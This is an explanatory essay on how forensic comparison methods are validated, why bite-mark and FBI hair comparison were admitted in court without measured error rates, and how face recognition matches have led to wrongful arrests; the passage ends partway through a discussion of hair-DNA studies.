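# How public agencies adopt unvalidated AI, and what earlier forensic scandals show

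## What does it mean to validate a forensic method?

Forensic feature comparison means judging whether two traces come from the same source by comparing their features. American police and prosecutors have relied on comparisons of fingerprints, hairs, bite marks, marks on bullets and pictures of faces, sometimes with bad results. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after face recognition software matched him to the suspect, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In the 1990s a court convicted Levon Brooks of murdering a child, almost entirely on bite-mark testimony, and he spent more than 13 years in prison before DNA testing identified the real killer, according to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology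 (PCAST).

Both men were harmed by the same kind of judgment, that two patterns came from the same person. Anyone who makes such judgments will sometimes get them wrong, with or without software. Validation means measuring how often this happens by testing the method on cases with known answers, under the conditions in which people will use it. The standard account of what that takes is PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), which a group of scientists and engineers wrote for President Obama. NIST, the federal measurement laboratory, works from a similar idea. In *NIST Scientific Foundation Reviews* (2018), Butler, Iyer and colleagues ask what empirical data support the methods that practitioners use.

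### Matches and mistakes

An examiner picks out features in a crime scene trace, looks for them in a sample from a known person, and decides whether the two agree closely enough to call a match. For DNA from a single person, that last decision follows a preset numerical rule, and PCAST calls such methods objective. For bite marks, hairs and fingerprints, it depends mostly on the examiner's judgment, and two examiners may notice different details or require different amounts of agreement. PCAST calls these methods subjective. A subjective method can still be valid, as PCAST judged fingerprint comparison to be, but nobody can check it by reading the manual.

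A false positive is a declared match between traces from different sources, and a false negative is a failure to match traces from the same source. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Two impressions of the same finger never look quite alike, so an examiner who demands near-perfect agreement will miss true matches. Accepting looser agreement avoids some of those misses, but the examiner will then match some prints from different people.

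Jurors need both rates to know what a match is worth. If examiners match 90 percent of the pairs that share a source and 5 percent of the pairs that do not, to use PCAST's illustrative figures, a match is 18 times as likely when the traces share a source as when they do not (0.90 divided by 0.05). But if examiners rely on a feature that nearly everybody has, and so also match 90 percent of the pairs that do not share a source, the ratio falls to 1 and jurors learn nothing from a match, however striking the resemblance. Judge John Potter said in an early DNA case in 1991 that without a probability, jurors cannot tell whether a matching pattern is as ordinary as a portrait with two eyes or "as unique as the Mona Lisa."

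An error in this sense can happen without anyone being at fault. A false positive can come from a swapped label or a tired examiner, but also from coincidence, when two people share every feature the examiner looked at. Statisticians count these coincidences as errors, though lawyers tend to take "error" to mean that somebody made a mistake.

### Why experience cannot supply the number

Examiners have often answered the question about error by citing their experience. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau had an error rate of one per 11 million cases, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years with one known mistake. As PCAST pointed out, the witness had assumed that every error had come to light.

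Examiners almost never learn from casework whether they were right, because nobody gives them the correct answer afterward. A guilty plea or a conviction looks like confirmation, but the match itself may have produced the plea or the verdict. Errors surface when something outside the laboratory happens to expose them. In 2004 an FBI examiner matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to a man in Oregon with "100 percent certainty," and the bureau held him for two weeks. Spanish authorities were working on the same print and could not confirm the match, but in most cases no second police force is checking the evidence.

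Experience is still useful. A surgeon, for example, can reasonably judge from experience whether a colleague acted properly in the operating room. But finding out how often two strangers' hairs look alike under a microscope requires counting. People who guess at such frequencies tend to guess very low. In an online experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors put the rate of false matches at about 1 in 5.5 million for fingerprints and 1 in a million for bite marks. The FBI's studies of fingerprint examiners suggest a rate of roughly one in several hundred.

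The US Department of Justice disputes part of this. In a published statement, it denied that only black-box studies (explained below) can establish error rates, and it argued that experience is a legitimate legal basis for expert testimony. The federal rule on experts does let experience qualify a witness, but a qualified witness can still be wrong at an unknown rate. PCAST (2017) reviewed its critics' replies in an addendum to its report and found that many thought a subjective method could do without black-box studies, but none had named another way to establish its validity.

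### Black-box studies

A black-box study measures how often examiners reach the right answer. Researchers give many examiners many pairs of samples, and only the researchers know which pairs share a source. They score the answers without asking how the examiners reached them. The FBI's study of fingerprint examiners, which PCAST cited as an excellent example, used 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. PCAST also wants people with no stake in the result to run or oversee such studies, fix the design in advance, and publish the data, and it wants more than one group to reach similar conclusions.

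A method's error rate can change greatly depending on whether the denominator includes inconclusive answers. PCAST gives the hypothetical example of a method that examiners try 1,000 times, with 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false positives and no correct answers. The error rate is 1 percent if it is calculated over all the trials, but 100 percent if it is calculated over only those in which an examiner reached a conclusion. The council argues for the second calculation because prosecutors typically bring conclusive answers to court.

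A perfect score on a short test is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 100 tests produce no false positives, the true false positive rate could still be 3 percent, because examiners with that rate would get through 100 tests without one about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After only 10 clean tests, the rate could be as high as 26 percent. PCAST says jurors should be told this upper limit, and never that the rate is zero.

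A validation study also needs problems that are hard enough. In some firearms studies, the researchers always included the true source among the options, which let examiners work partly by elimination. According to PCAST, these "closed-set" studies understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold. Better designs still have a weakness that is difficult to remove. Statisticians cited in the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for federal judges, note that examiners volunteer for these studies and that many drop out or leave problems unanswered. The people who finish are probably not the worst in the field, so it seems safer to treat a published error rate as a low estimate for ordinary casework.

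### Valid in principle and valid in the case

PCAST considers a forensic method foundationally valid when repeated studies show that it can work and measure its error rate. An examiner who repeats a comparison should get the same result, other examiners should get it too, and the result should be right. Consistent results can still be wrong, because examiners who have all learned the same mistaken rule will agree with one another.

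Validity as applied means there is evidence that the examiner used the method properly in the case at hand, within the limits of what researchers have tested. Examiners must have shown that they can do the work on realistic problems, followed the procedure, and kept notes that others can check. Their testimony must claim no more than the studies support. The National Academies give the example of a skilled examiner using a sound method on a print so smudged or incomplete that the tests included nothing like it, so the error rate from the studies does not cover that print.

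An error rate measured on clean marks can be far too low for smeared ones. In an invented example, each mark has ten features, and any two people agree on any one feature half the time, independently of the others. The examiner declares a match when every visible feature agrees. On clean marks all ten are visible, so two strangers match by chance once in 1,024 comparisons (one half multiplied by itself ten times). A laboratory tests the method on many thousands of clean marks and honestly reports about one false match in a thousand. Then a detective brings in a smeared mark with three readable features. Strangers now match one time in eight, though the examiner and the rule are the same. A sensible examiner might refuse to compare such a mark, but researchers can learn whether examiners do refuse, and where they draw the line, only by testing them on smeared marks.

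The number of people compared with a mark matters as much as the mark's quality. The false match rate for the clean marks is roughly 1 in 1,000, which is the chance of a wrong match if police compare a mark with one innocent suspect. If they compare it with a file of 10,000 innocent people, they should expect about ten wrong matches, even though the method is just as accurate. If the culprit is also in the file, about eleven people will match, and a detective who picks among them with no other evidence will usually pick someone innocent.

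The National Academies give a DNA example. A profile shared by one person in a million will be shared by about 300 people in a country of 300 million. If a prosecutor tells the jury there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the defendant is not the source, the prosecutor has confused the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent. This common mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Police facial recognition searches compare one picture with large files of photographs, so the same problem arises.

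### What judges ask

Admissibility is a judge's decision on whether a jury may hear a piece of evidence. American courts use two main tests for scientific evidence, and which one applies depends on the court.

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The court held that a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs." Frye leaves the decision to experts, so the outcome depends largely on which experts are consulted. Bite-mark comparison is easily accepted if the field consists of dentists who practice it. PCAST reads the case more broadly, pointing out that the 1923 court looked to physiologists and psychologists, not lie-detector operators.

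In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that *Frye* no longer governed federal courts. It made the trial judge a gatekeeper who must decide whether the reasoning behind the testimony is scientifically valid. The Court named five factors to weigh: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it, which had been the whole of the *Frye* test. The Court called the inquiry flexible, so a technique need not satisfy every factor.

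Daubert interpreted Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which now requires that testimony come from "reliable principles and methods" and that the expert have reliably applied them to the facts of the case. PCAST designed foundational validity and validity as applied to match those two requirements. A 2023 amendment clarified that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. More than half the states have similar rules, while the others keep Frye or a variant of it. After Daubert, judges mostly kept admitting methods with no measured error rate, although the decision should in principle have made that difficult.

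### Leads and evidence

The admissibility tests govern what a jury hears. Police work under looser rules, and for good reason, since detectives have long followed tips and hunches that no judge would admit. An investigative lead helps police decide where to look and is not meant to prove anything in court. PCAST accepted that investigators may use exploratory methods, but added in a footnote that these should still have a sound scientific basis, to avoid false accusations. The council repeated in its addendum that it had not addressed investigations.

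The National Academies wrote in 2025 that police used face recognition software's suggestions as investigative leads, and that courts had not yet admitted its output as identification evidence at trial. Prosecutors have therefore rarely had to defend its error rate under Frye or Daubert.

A lead can do serious damage without reaching a jury. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent six months in jail because of a face recognition mistake, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). In Osorio's case, ID Tech reports, the complaint alleges that police policy in Florence, Kentucky, allowed officers to use a face recognition match only as a lead, and that the detective did not adequately verify who the suspect was. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let the suit go forward,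 ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." A detective cannot sensibly decide how much corroboration a match needs without some idea of how often such matches are wrong.

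## Why was bite-mark comparison accepted without proof that it works?

American judges admitted bite-mark comparison largely because they saw it as simple matching, which a dentist could demonstrate and jurors could check by eye. They did not require an error rate, and none was available. Researchers have since tested most of the dentists' assumptions and found little support for them.

### From wound to opinion

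An examiner first decides whether human teeth made an injury, usually a bruise or a scrape. If so, the examiner photographs it beside a ruler, swabs it for saliva, and obtains a cast of the suspect's teeth. In the traditional method, the examiner traces the biting edges of the front teeth from the cast onto a transparent sheet, then lays the sheet over a life-size photograph of the wound. Some examiners now make these overlays by computer, and some press the cast into wax to make a test bite. The examiner then judges whether the outline and the bruises agree. Under the current guidelines of the American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO), which certifies dentists for this work, the examiner can exclude the suspect, decline to exclude the suspect, or call the evidence inconclusive. In 2016 PCAST found that the board's standards did not properly define how much similarity an examiner needed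 to see.

Dentists also identify dead bodies from dental records. This is much easier than matching a bite mark to a person, because they can compare X-rays of all the teeth with records made in life, while a bite mark normally shows only the front teeth. The reputation dentists had earned by identifying bodies probably made their claims about bite marks easier to believe.

*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a NIST review of about 400 publications, sets out three things that must be true for bite-mark comparison to reliably identify the biter. People's front teeth must differ enough to tell one person from another, skin must record those differences accurately, and examiners must interpret the marks correctly.

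### How it got into court

In 1960 Ron Fearnhead, a British dentist, tried to match models of people's teeth to bites they had made in cheese, apples and chocolate. He succeeded, but he also found a model of somebody else's teeth that fitted the marks "just as perfectly as the models of the jaws that made them." He concluded that courts should never admit identifications based on bruises in flesh, and should be very wary even of marks in food, which holds a shape much better than skin.

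Some American dentists promoted the technique anyway. Chris Fabricant, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, sued for access to the ABFO's archives and wrote a book about what he found. He told The Intercept that the dentist Lowell Levine had published an article admitting that there was no science behind the technique, while lobbying for dentists to have a role in criminal cases. Fabricant has spent years fighting bite-mark evidence in court, so he is not a neutral source, but he was working from the field's own papers.

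In the 1970s, a few years after Levine's article, prosecutors in the California case *People v. Marx* accused Walter Marx of murdering his landlady. Their case was circumstantial except for a bite that had nearly severed her nose. Cartilage keeps the shape of teeth far better than skin, so this was an unusually good mark. Three dentists testified against Marx. The trial judge conceded that nobody had tested the technique's basic assumptions but admitted the testimony, reasoning that the dentists were simply matching teeth to an injury. Fabricant thinks Marx was probably guilty, but courts around the country then cited the case to admit bite marks in general, including the bruises that Fearnhead had warned about.

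Massachusetts also allowed bite-mark comparison, but for a different reason. Gary Cifizzari, whom a jury had convicted of murder almost entirely on the testimony of three dentists, argued on appeal that scientists had not accepted the method. In 1986 the state's high court ruled that prosecutors did not need to show acceptance, only that procedures "such as X-rays, models, and photographs" were reliable. Those procedures are reliable, but an accurate photograph of a bruise and an accurate model of a man's teeth do not show that anyone can tell whether the teeth made the bruise, which was the claim the jury had relied on. DNA testing later excluded Cifizzari, and he was freed in 2019 after 35 years in prison.

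Courts that asked whether bite-mark comparison was accepted tended to rely on forensic dentists for the answer. The American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO) first published guidelines for bite-mark analysis in 1986, and judges treated its views as those of the relevant scientific community. The board has a clear conflict of interest, according to the American Bar Association's *Once Bitten*, because forensic dentists run it and many of them perform the comparisons. The evidence that teeth are unique was also circular. In the 1970s there was little research on how much teeth vary, and dentists "confirmed" uniqueness by asserting it in court, according to *Exploring the degrees of distortion in simulated human bite marks*.

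### Testing the assumptions

In 1984 Raymond Rawson and colleagues gave the field an impressive number when they calculated, from 397 bites made in wax, that the chance of two people producing the same pattern was less than one in six trillion. They multiplied the frequencies of separate measurements, which works only if the measurements are independent. Crowding in the jaw, however, can push several teeth out of line at once. If one person in ten has a twisted left incisor and one in ten has a twisted right one, multiplying gives one person in a hundred with both, but if the two twists always occur together, the true figure is one in ten. Rawson's group never checked its calculation by comparing the bites with one another.

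Mary Bush, a dentist at the University at Buffalo, and two colleagues checked Rawson's model using laser scans of 344 dental casts. Under the model, the chance of finding even one match on five teeth in such a collection was less than one in a million, but they found 32. The casts form about 59,000 pairs, so if each match is a pair, roughly one pair in 1,800 matched. A bite mark that narrowed the suspects that much would still be useful evidence if skin recorded teeth as well as a laser scanner does.

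Skin does not reliably record the shape of the teeth that bit it. When Bush and colleagues used one set of teeth to bite cadaver skin repeatedly, no two of the marks looked the same. Lewis and Marroquin pressed tooth-shaped stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers, who held their arms in one of four positions. In the resulting marks, the width of a single tooth was off by as much as 54 percent and the width of the arch by as much as 42 percent. Examiners have tried to correct for stretching by enlarging or shrinking the photograph, but skin stretches unevenly within a single bite, so no single adjustment can correct the whole mark. If examiners are allowed to blame distortion for a poor fit, they can also dismiss differences that should have cleared the suspect.

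Examiners also disagree about what an injury shows. According to CSIDDS's *US forensic group's own research undermines itself* (2015), the ABFO wanted to show that its new decision chart worked, but the resulting study was embarrassing. In *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, Freeman and Pretty (2015) tested the chart by showing photographs of 100 injuries to 39 certified analysts with an average of 20 years' experience. For each injury, the analysts had to say whether there was enough evidence to judge if it was a human bite, whether it was one, and whether they could make out arches and individual tooth marks. An examiner has to answer these questions before looking at any suspect's teeth.

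According to PCAST, 38 analysts completed Freeman and Pretty's study of 100 cases. They agreed unanimously on whether there was enough evidence to judge if the injury was a bite mark in only 4 cases, and at least 90 percent of them agreed in 20. At least 90 percent agreed on all three of the study's questions in 8 cases. Because the study measured only agreement, it could not show who was right, but when certified examiners disagree about whether teeth made an injury, some of them must be wrong.

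Two other groups reported similar results. Fifteen Australian forensic dentists described six injuries in widely varying ways, and the most experienced tended to disagree most about whether a mark came from human teeth. In Britain, Reesu and Brown showed forensic dentists the same marks twice, eight weeks apart, and found that individual dentists contradicted their earlier opinions.

PCAST found only a handful of studies that measured whether examiners could name the right biter.

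| Published | Examiners | Test | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2 | Match photographs of 24 volunteers' bites in fresh pig skin to models of their teeth | 28% of photographs taken at once, 65% after an hour, 84% after a day |
| 2001 | 32 ABFO-certified | Compare 4 marks with 7 dental models, including the 4 true sources | 11% of comparisons with a wrong source rated at least a "possible" match |
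| 2001 | 10 ABFO-certified | Judge 10 marks on pigs, each with two possible sources | 15.9% false positives on average |
| 2010 | 29, of whom 9 ABFO-certified | Match 18 marks on live pigs to three sets of teeth, or to none of them | Certified examiners matched 17% of the marks from a fourth set of teeth to one of the three |

These studies are small and pigs are an imperfect stand-in for people, so 17 percent is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of bite-mark comparison. The real rate could well be higher, because three of the four tests were wholly or mostly closed-set, and a struggling victim's skin moves and swells in ways that a laboratory cannot easily copy. Even 11 percent is far above the false positive rate of fingerprint examiners in the FBI's studies. PCAST concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from valid, thought it unlikely ever to become so, and advised against spending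 much money on trying to make it valid.

### The case against Keith Harward

In September 1982 a man dressed as a sailor murdered a man in Newport News, Virginia, and raped the victim's wife, biting her legs. Police turned to the crew of a Navy ship in dry dock nearby. Dentists on board examined the teeth and dental records of between 1,000 and 3,000 men. They picked out Keith Harward for further examination, but a forensic dentist then excluded him as the biter.

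Six months later, detectives heard that Harward's girlfriend had accused him of biting her in a dispute. They sent his dental molds to two ABFO-certified dentists, including Lowell Levine, and both said he was the biter. The naval and local dentists who had cleared him then changed their minds. His own lawyers consulted two more forensic dentists, who also blamed him. In all, six dentists identified the wrong man, according to the Innocence Project's *Description of Bite Mark Exonerations* (2023). At Harward's second trial, Levine testified that it was a "practical impossibility" for anyone else to have left the marks.

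DNA testing excluded Harward and pointed to another sailor from the same ship, who had died in an Ohio prison in 2006. The Virginia Supreme Court declared Harward innocent in April 2016, after more than three decades.

The six matching opinions were not independent tests. The dentists who reversed themselves did so after certified colleagues had identified Harward, though nothing about the wounds had changed. The original search was also risky because it covered a large file. At the one-in-six error rate of the pig experiments, screening 1,000 innocent men would implicate more than 160 of them. The detectives had only a story about a quarrel to single out Harward.

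### How many people?

The Innocence Project's list contains 39 cases, made up of 32 wrongful convictions and 7 wrongful indictments. Other published totals mostly differ in what they count and when. The Intercept's "at least 35" matches the 28 convictions and 7 indictments on the list after Mississippi dropped its case against Eddie Lee Howard in January 2021. Totals of 24 and 26 match the convictions alone in 2018 and early 2020. Forensic dentists have cited a much lower figure, 8 of the 204 cases on the Innocence Project's website in April 2023. The figure is probably lower because the website lists the organization's own clients, while the list of 39 also includes people whom other lawyers freed.

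A few of the 39 cases on the list are weaker examples. A judge threw out the convictions of Leigh Stubbs and Tammy Vance because the defense never learned of an FBI video analysis. The judge did not rule on the bite-mark testimony, and both women later pleaded no contest to drug possession. In Calvin Washington's case, the dentist excluded Washington and implicated his codefendant. But the list also leaves out anyone whose case was never reopened, and many old cases have no DNA left to test. We can't calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many bite-mark opinions dentists have offered or how many were right.

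The damage appears to extend beyond a few rogue dentists. Michael West, a Mississippi dentist, was involved in only 9 of the 39 cases. Of the 28 dentists on the list, 22 were certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology. Rawson, who made the one-in-six-trillion calculation, chaired the board's committee on bite-mark standards and called the evidence against Robert Lee Stinson "overwhelming." Stinson spent 23 years in prison before DNA testing excluded him.

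### The NIST review and the dentists' reply

NIST released a draft of its review in October 2022 and published the final version, Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues' *Bitemark Analysis* (2023), the following March. The review found that the data supported none of the assumptions about teeth, skin and examiners. It went further than many critics had by concluding that the evidence does not support using bite marks to rule suspects out, any more than to keep them in.

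Three organizations of forensic dentists, including the ABFO, replied jointly in the AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*. They agreed that the accuracy of marks on skin is uncertain, that disagreement among examiners is a major issue, and that DNA had proved some past opinions wrong. But they said that the profession had long ago stopped naming individual biters, and that NIST was therefore criticizing a claim nobody still made. They also pointed out that the review's authors included no forensic dentists, and that other examiners get useful evidence from partial fingerprints and tire marks.

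The dentists are right that the guidelines have changed. The ABFO's 2018 version does not approve the word "match," and rules now forbid certified dentists to identify a specific biter, as Derek Draft (2025) describes in the *Texas Dental Journal*. The dentists are less convincing when they place the misidentifications in the 1980s and 1990s, because the Innocence Project's list includes a Mississippi trial in 2001 and a Pennsylvania conviction in 2006. Their comparison with fingerprints also weakens their case, because researchers have measured how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes on the partial prints that police find at crime scenes.

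The dentists also objected that NIST relied on unpublished research, apparently Freeman and Pretty's, and that examiners in such studies may have lacked clear criteria and common training. The first complaint is fair, although a statistician reviewed the raw data for PCAST. The second is an odd defense, because Freeman and Pretty tested the board's own certified analysts, who presumably had no clearer criteria in court than in the study.

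The most serious disagreement is over using bite marks to rule out suspects. The dentists argue that bite marks can clear innocent people, so giving up the method would be unjust. That argument would be strong if exclusions were reliable. In the Levon Brooks case, West compared the marks on the victim with the teeth of 13 suspects and testified that only Brooks could have made them. One of the 12 he excluded, Justin Albert Johnson, later confessed to the murder. Johnson had also killed the child in another Mississippi case, in which Kennedy Brewer was sent to death row on West's testimony.

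### Bite marks in 2025 and 2026

In a 2011 deposition, West himself said he no longer believed that human bite marks were unique, or that the system was "reliable enough to be used in court." Texas's forensic science commission recommended in 2016 that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until researchers had validated them. But the old assumption still appears in the dental literature. *Evaluation of Bitemark Analysis's Potential Application in Forensic Identification* (Christoloukas, Mitsea et al., 2024) starts from the assumption that human teeth are unique.

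Court disputes over bite marks are now mainly about old convictions. Louisiana sentenced Jimmie Duncan to death in 1998 for killing his girlfriend's toddler, largely because of West's analysis. West did not testify because the ABFO had suspended him for misidentifying tooth marks, according to *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis* (Webster, 2025), but his findings were still used at the trial. A video that jurors never saw shows him grinding a mold of Duncan's teeth into the girl's body, apparently creating the marks. West has said that this was a legitimate "direct comparison." In June 2026 the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld a ruling that threw out the conviction, according to *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner* (ProPublica, 2026). The district attorney had said that he would retry Duncan if he lost, and Duncan still faced that possibility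 in September, according to *Jimmie Duncan Deserves His Life Back* (Kissinger, 2026).

An Oregon law lists bite-mark analysis as a discredited forensic science, and the state's own lawyers agreed that it required a court to vacate Robert Lyons's murder conviction, according to Bowers's *Forensics* (2026). Police arrested Lyons in 1989. He left custody on July 17, 2026, and was the first person to have a conviction vacated under the new law, according to Wilson's *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (2026).

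An Alabama jury convicted Charles McCrory of murdering his wife in 1985, after a state expert matched his teeth to a supposed bite mark on her body. In 2022 a state court refused him a new trial, relying on a 1987 Alabama decision that had cited *Marx*. On September 21, 2026, federal judge R. Austin Huffaker Jr. overturned the conviction, calling bite-mark analysis "nothing more than rank speculation," and gave the state six months to retry McCrory or release him. The attorney general's office asked the judge to reconsider, and McCrory was still in prison in late October (Segura and Smith, 2026, *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder*).

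## What went wrong with FBI hair comparison?

FBI hair examiners told jurors far more than a microscope can show, and reviewers later found that they had done so in nearly every trial checked. As with bite marks, nobody had properly measured how often examiners linked a trace to the wrong person. A laboratory can have either problem without the other, since examiners can exaggerate the results of a sound test or describe those of a poor one in careful words.

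### Under the microscope

A hair makes better evidence than a bruise because it doesn't swell and largely keeps its structure after it falls out. Overlapping scales called the cuticle cover the outside. The cortex beneath them holds grains of pigment and tiny air pockets, and a core called the medulla runs down the middle.

A 2016 background paper from the Department of Justice describes how examiners use these features. They first decide whether the hair is human and which part of the body it came from, since they can compare head hairs only with head hairs. Gray hairs and fragments usually show too little to be useful. They then view the crime scene hair side by side with hairs from a known person under a comparison microscope. They conclude that the person could be the source, that the person could not be, or that the comparison is inconclusive.

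An examiner may need about 50 hairs from a known person and look at more than 20 characteristics, according to *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023), a study for the National Registry of Exonerations, which records American cases of convicted people who were later cleared. The sample has to be large because hairs from one head differ. Some examiners will call a crime scene hair "consistent" if its features fall within the sample's range, even if no single hair in the sample has all of them. The more a person's hairs vary, the more strangers' hairs will also fall within that range.

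A similarity between hairs can legitimately show that a person belongs to the group who might have left the hair, but jurors also need to know whether that group contains ten people or ten million. Two former heads of the FBI's hair unit, Myron Scholberg and Alan Robillard, later said that nobody had properly trained them to answer that question.

Examiners could not have looked up how common a type of hair was, because no national database of hair types exists, as Tucker (2015) reported in *FBI hair analysis problems reveal limits of forensic science*. The hair examiners on OSAC, a body that drafts forensic standards under NIST, say that tracking how common each type is would not be feasible, because hair changes with age, surroundings and cosmetics. A blood type normally stays the same for life. A database would also be of little use if examiners classified hairs inconsistently. In a 1990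 experiment that PCAST describes, two examiners often classified the same hairs differently, and each examiner's classifications varied from day to day.

### The review

The exonerations of three men from Washington, D.C., set off the review. At the 1982 trial of Donald Gates, an FBI examiner called his hairs "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on the victim's body. Kirk Odom spent more than 20 years in prison for rape after a woman identified him and an FBI specialist said a hair on her nightgown was similar to his. According to *Bad Hair* (Garrett, 2016), Santae Tribble was a teenager with several alibi witnesses, but prosecutors had hairs from the killer's stocking mask. DNA testing contradicted the hair evidence in all three cases, and courts cleared the men between 2009 and 2012. Each case involved a different FBI examiner, so the bureau could not blame one person.

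In July 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They looked at cases from before 2000, when the FBI began routinely testing hair for DNA, in which examiners had linked a defendant to a crime. Nearly 3,000 cases qualified for review. The four organizations had reviewed about 500 of them by April 2015, when they announced their first results in a joint release, *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (Innocence Project, 2015).

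In 268 of the cases reviewed, an examiner gave trial testimony incriminating the defendant. Reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96 percent. At least 35 of the 268 cases ended in a death sentence, and the testimony in 33 of those contained errors. By the time of the announcement, states had executed nine of the condemned defendants, and five more had died on death row of other causes.

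According to the joint release, 26 of 28 examiners made erroneous statements in testimony or laboratory reports. Norman Reimer, who ran the defense lawyers' association, put the number at 26 of 27 in The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. Twenty-eight is probably the right total, since the release gives it twice and Reimer's footnote cites the release by a title that includes "26 of 28."

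### How examiners overstated the evidence

The organizations had agreed in advance to count it as an error if an examiner implied that a hair could have come from only one person, attached a probability to the match, or used the number of hairs they had examined to make the match sound stronger.

Scholberg, the former unit chief, did two of these things at the trial of Emerson Stevens, whom the registry now lists as exonerated. In his report, Scholberg wrote only that a hair was microscopically like the victim's and could have come from her. At trial he added that the hair had "a unique pattern," which implied a single source. According to the prosecutor's closing argument, he also said it was unlikely that two people would have hair he could not tell apart. Cole and colleagues classify the second remark as an unfounded claim about probability, because nobody knew how many people had similar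 hair.

In 1985, the forensic scientist Peter De Forest complained about examiners who wrote a modest report and then appealed to experience in court, testifying that they had looked at thousands of hairs and never found two people's alike. Such examiners have not compared every hair with every other, and cannot remember them well enough to do so mentally. Wisconsin Watch adds that even billions of comparisons would not show how many people share the same kind of hair. The FBI's fingerprint chief made much the same mistake in claiming one error in 11 million cases.

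Scholberg was not the only examiner who was more careful in writing than in court. By 2018 the reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 trial transcripts (93 percent) but in only 856 of 1,729 laboratory reports (50 percent). Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. That is plausible, but these numbers cannot establish it. Testimony is longer than a report, so there are more chances for error, and many of the reports probably came from cases that ended in guilty pleas. A fairer test would compare reports and testimony from the same cases.

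### What the 96 percent does and does not measure

The 96 percent figure refers to errors in what FBI examiners said, though many headlines treated it as the share of hairs they had matched wrongly. Reviewers read the examiners' statements but did not re-examine the hairs. An examiner who told jurors that a hair could only be the defendant's had made an error even if the hair was his. David Kaye, a law professor, pointed out that the review did not show that hair comparison gives the wrong answer in over 90 percent of cases. In principle, the share of wrong matches could have been anything from zero to 100 percent. The figure also doesn't show how many defendants were innocent, since prosecutors usually had other evidence.

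The figure may also be a crude measure of exaggeration. A single erroneous statement was enough for a whole transcript to be counted as faulty, even if the witness had elsewhere warned that hair comparison was not an exact science. In one case, the error concerned whether a hair in storage had become tangled with a thread. Kaye (2015), in *Ultracrepidarianism in Forensic Science*, questioned whether the review could reliably measure overclaiming and asked for its materials to be opened to researchers. But reviewers counted more than 2,000 errors in the 450 faulty transcripts, an average of between four and five each, so isolated errors probably don't account for most of the total.

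A hair comparison can be wrong even when the expert words it carefully. In the Central Park jogger case, the hair expert testified only that hairs found on Kevin Richardson "could have" come from the victim, wording that the FBI's reviewers would have accepted. The prosecutor then told jurors that one of the hairs "matched." After DNA evidence cast doubt on the convictions, an FBI unit chief said that the hairs were not suitable for comparison.

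Cole and colleagues counted at least 129 people wrongly convicted at least partly on hair comparison, 15 of whom were sentenced to death. In 99 of the cases, a witness from outside the FBI had linked a hair to the defendant or the crime, and by the FBI's standards 61 percent of those witnesses had said nothing wrong. The researchers conclude that phrases such as "consistent with" did as much damage as exaggeration. They may be right, but they lacked complete transcripts for about 70 percent of the cases, so they probably missed some overstatements. And if most hair experts spoke carefully, careful testimony would appear in most wrongful convictions even if it persuaded jurors less often than exaggeration did.

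### How often were the matches wrong?

The usual evidence for hair comparison came from Barry Gaudette, whose first study appeared in 1974. One examiner compared hairs from 100 people and failed to distinguish only 9 pairs out of about 370,000, which suggested that false matches were rarer than one in 40,000. But the examiner knew the hairs came from different people and could have looked harder for differences. Someone who never declares a match would get a perfect score on this test. The two examiners in the 1990 experiment also found no matches between different people, but when they compared 15 pairs from the same head, each recognized only 2.

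Gaudette's 1978 test was closer to casework. He gave each of three trainees a hair and asked them to find matches among 100 hairs from 100 different people. Between them they declared six matches, of which three were wrong. One trainee, after consulting others, withdrew one of the wrong matches but stood by the other two. Gaudette thought one of those two could be ruled out. Another experienced examiner also thought one could be ruled out, but picked the other.

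The trainees wrongly declared a match in three of roughly 300 comparisons, a false positive rate of about 1 percent. Yet half of the matches they declared were wrong. Both figures are correct, but a juror who has just heard about a match would want to know the second. Much of the argument over the FBI's own study is about the difference between these two figures.

*Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons* (Houck and Budowle, 2002) compared the results of the two methods in 170 hair examinations from FBI cases between 1996 and 2000. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, and laboratories can often recover it from a hair without a root. Examiners had associated 80 of the hairs with a known person under a microscope, but the DNA showed that 9 of the 80 came from somebody else. The true number of wrong associations may be higher, because maternal relatives share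 this DNA and unrelated people sometimes do.

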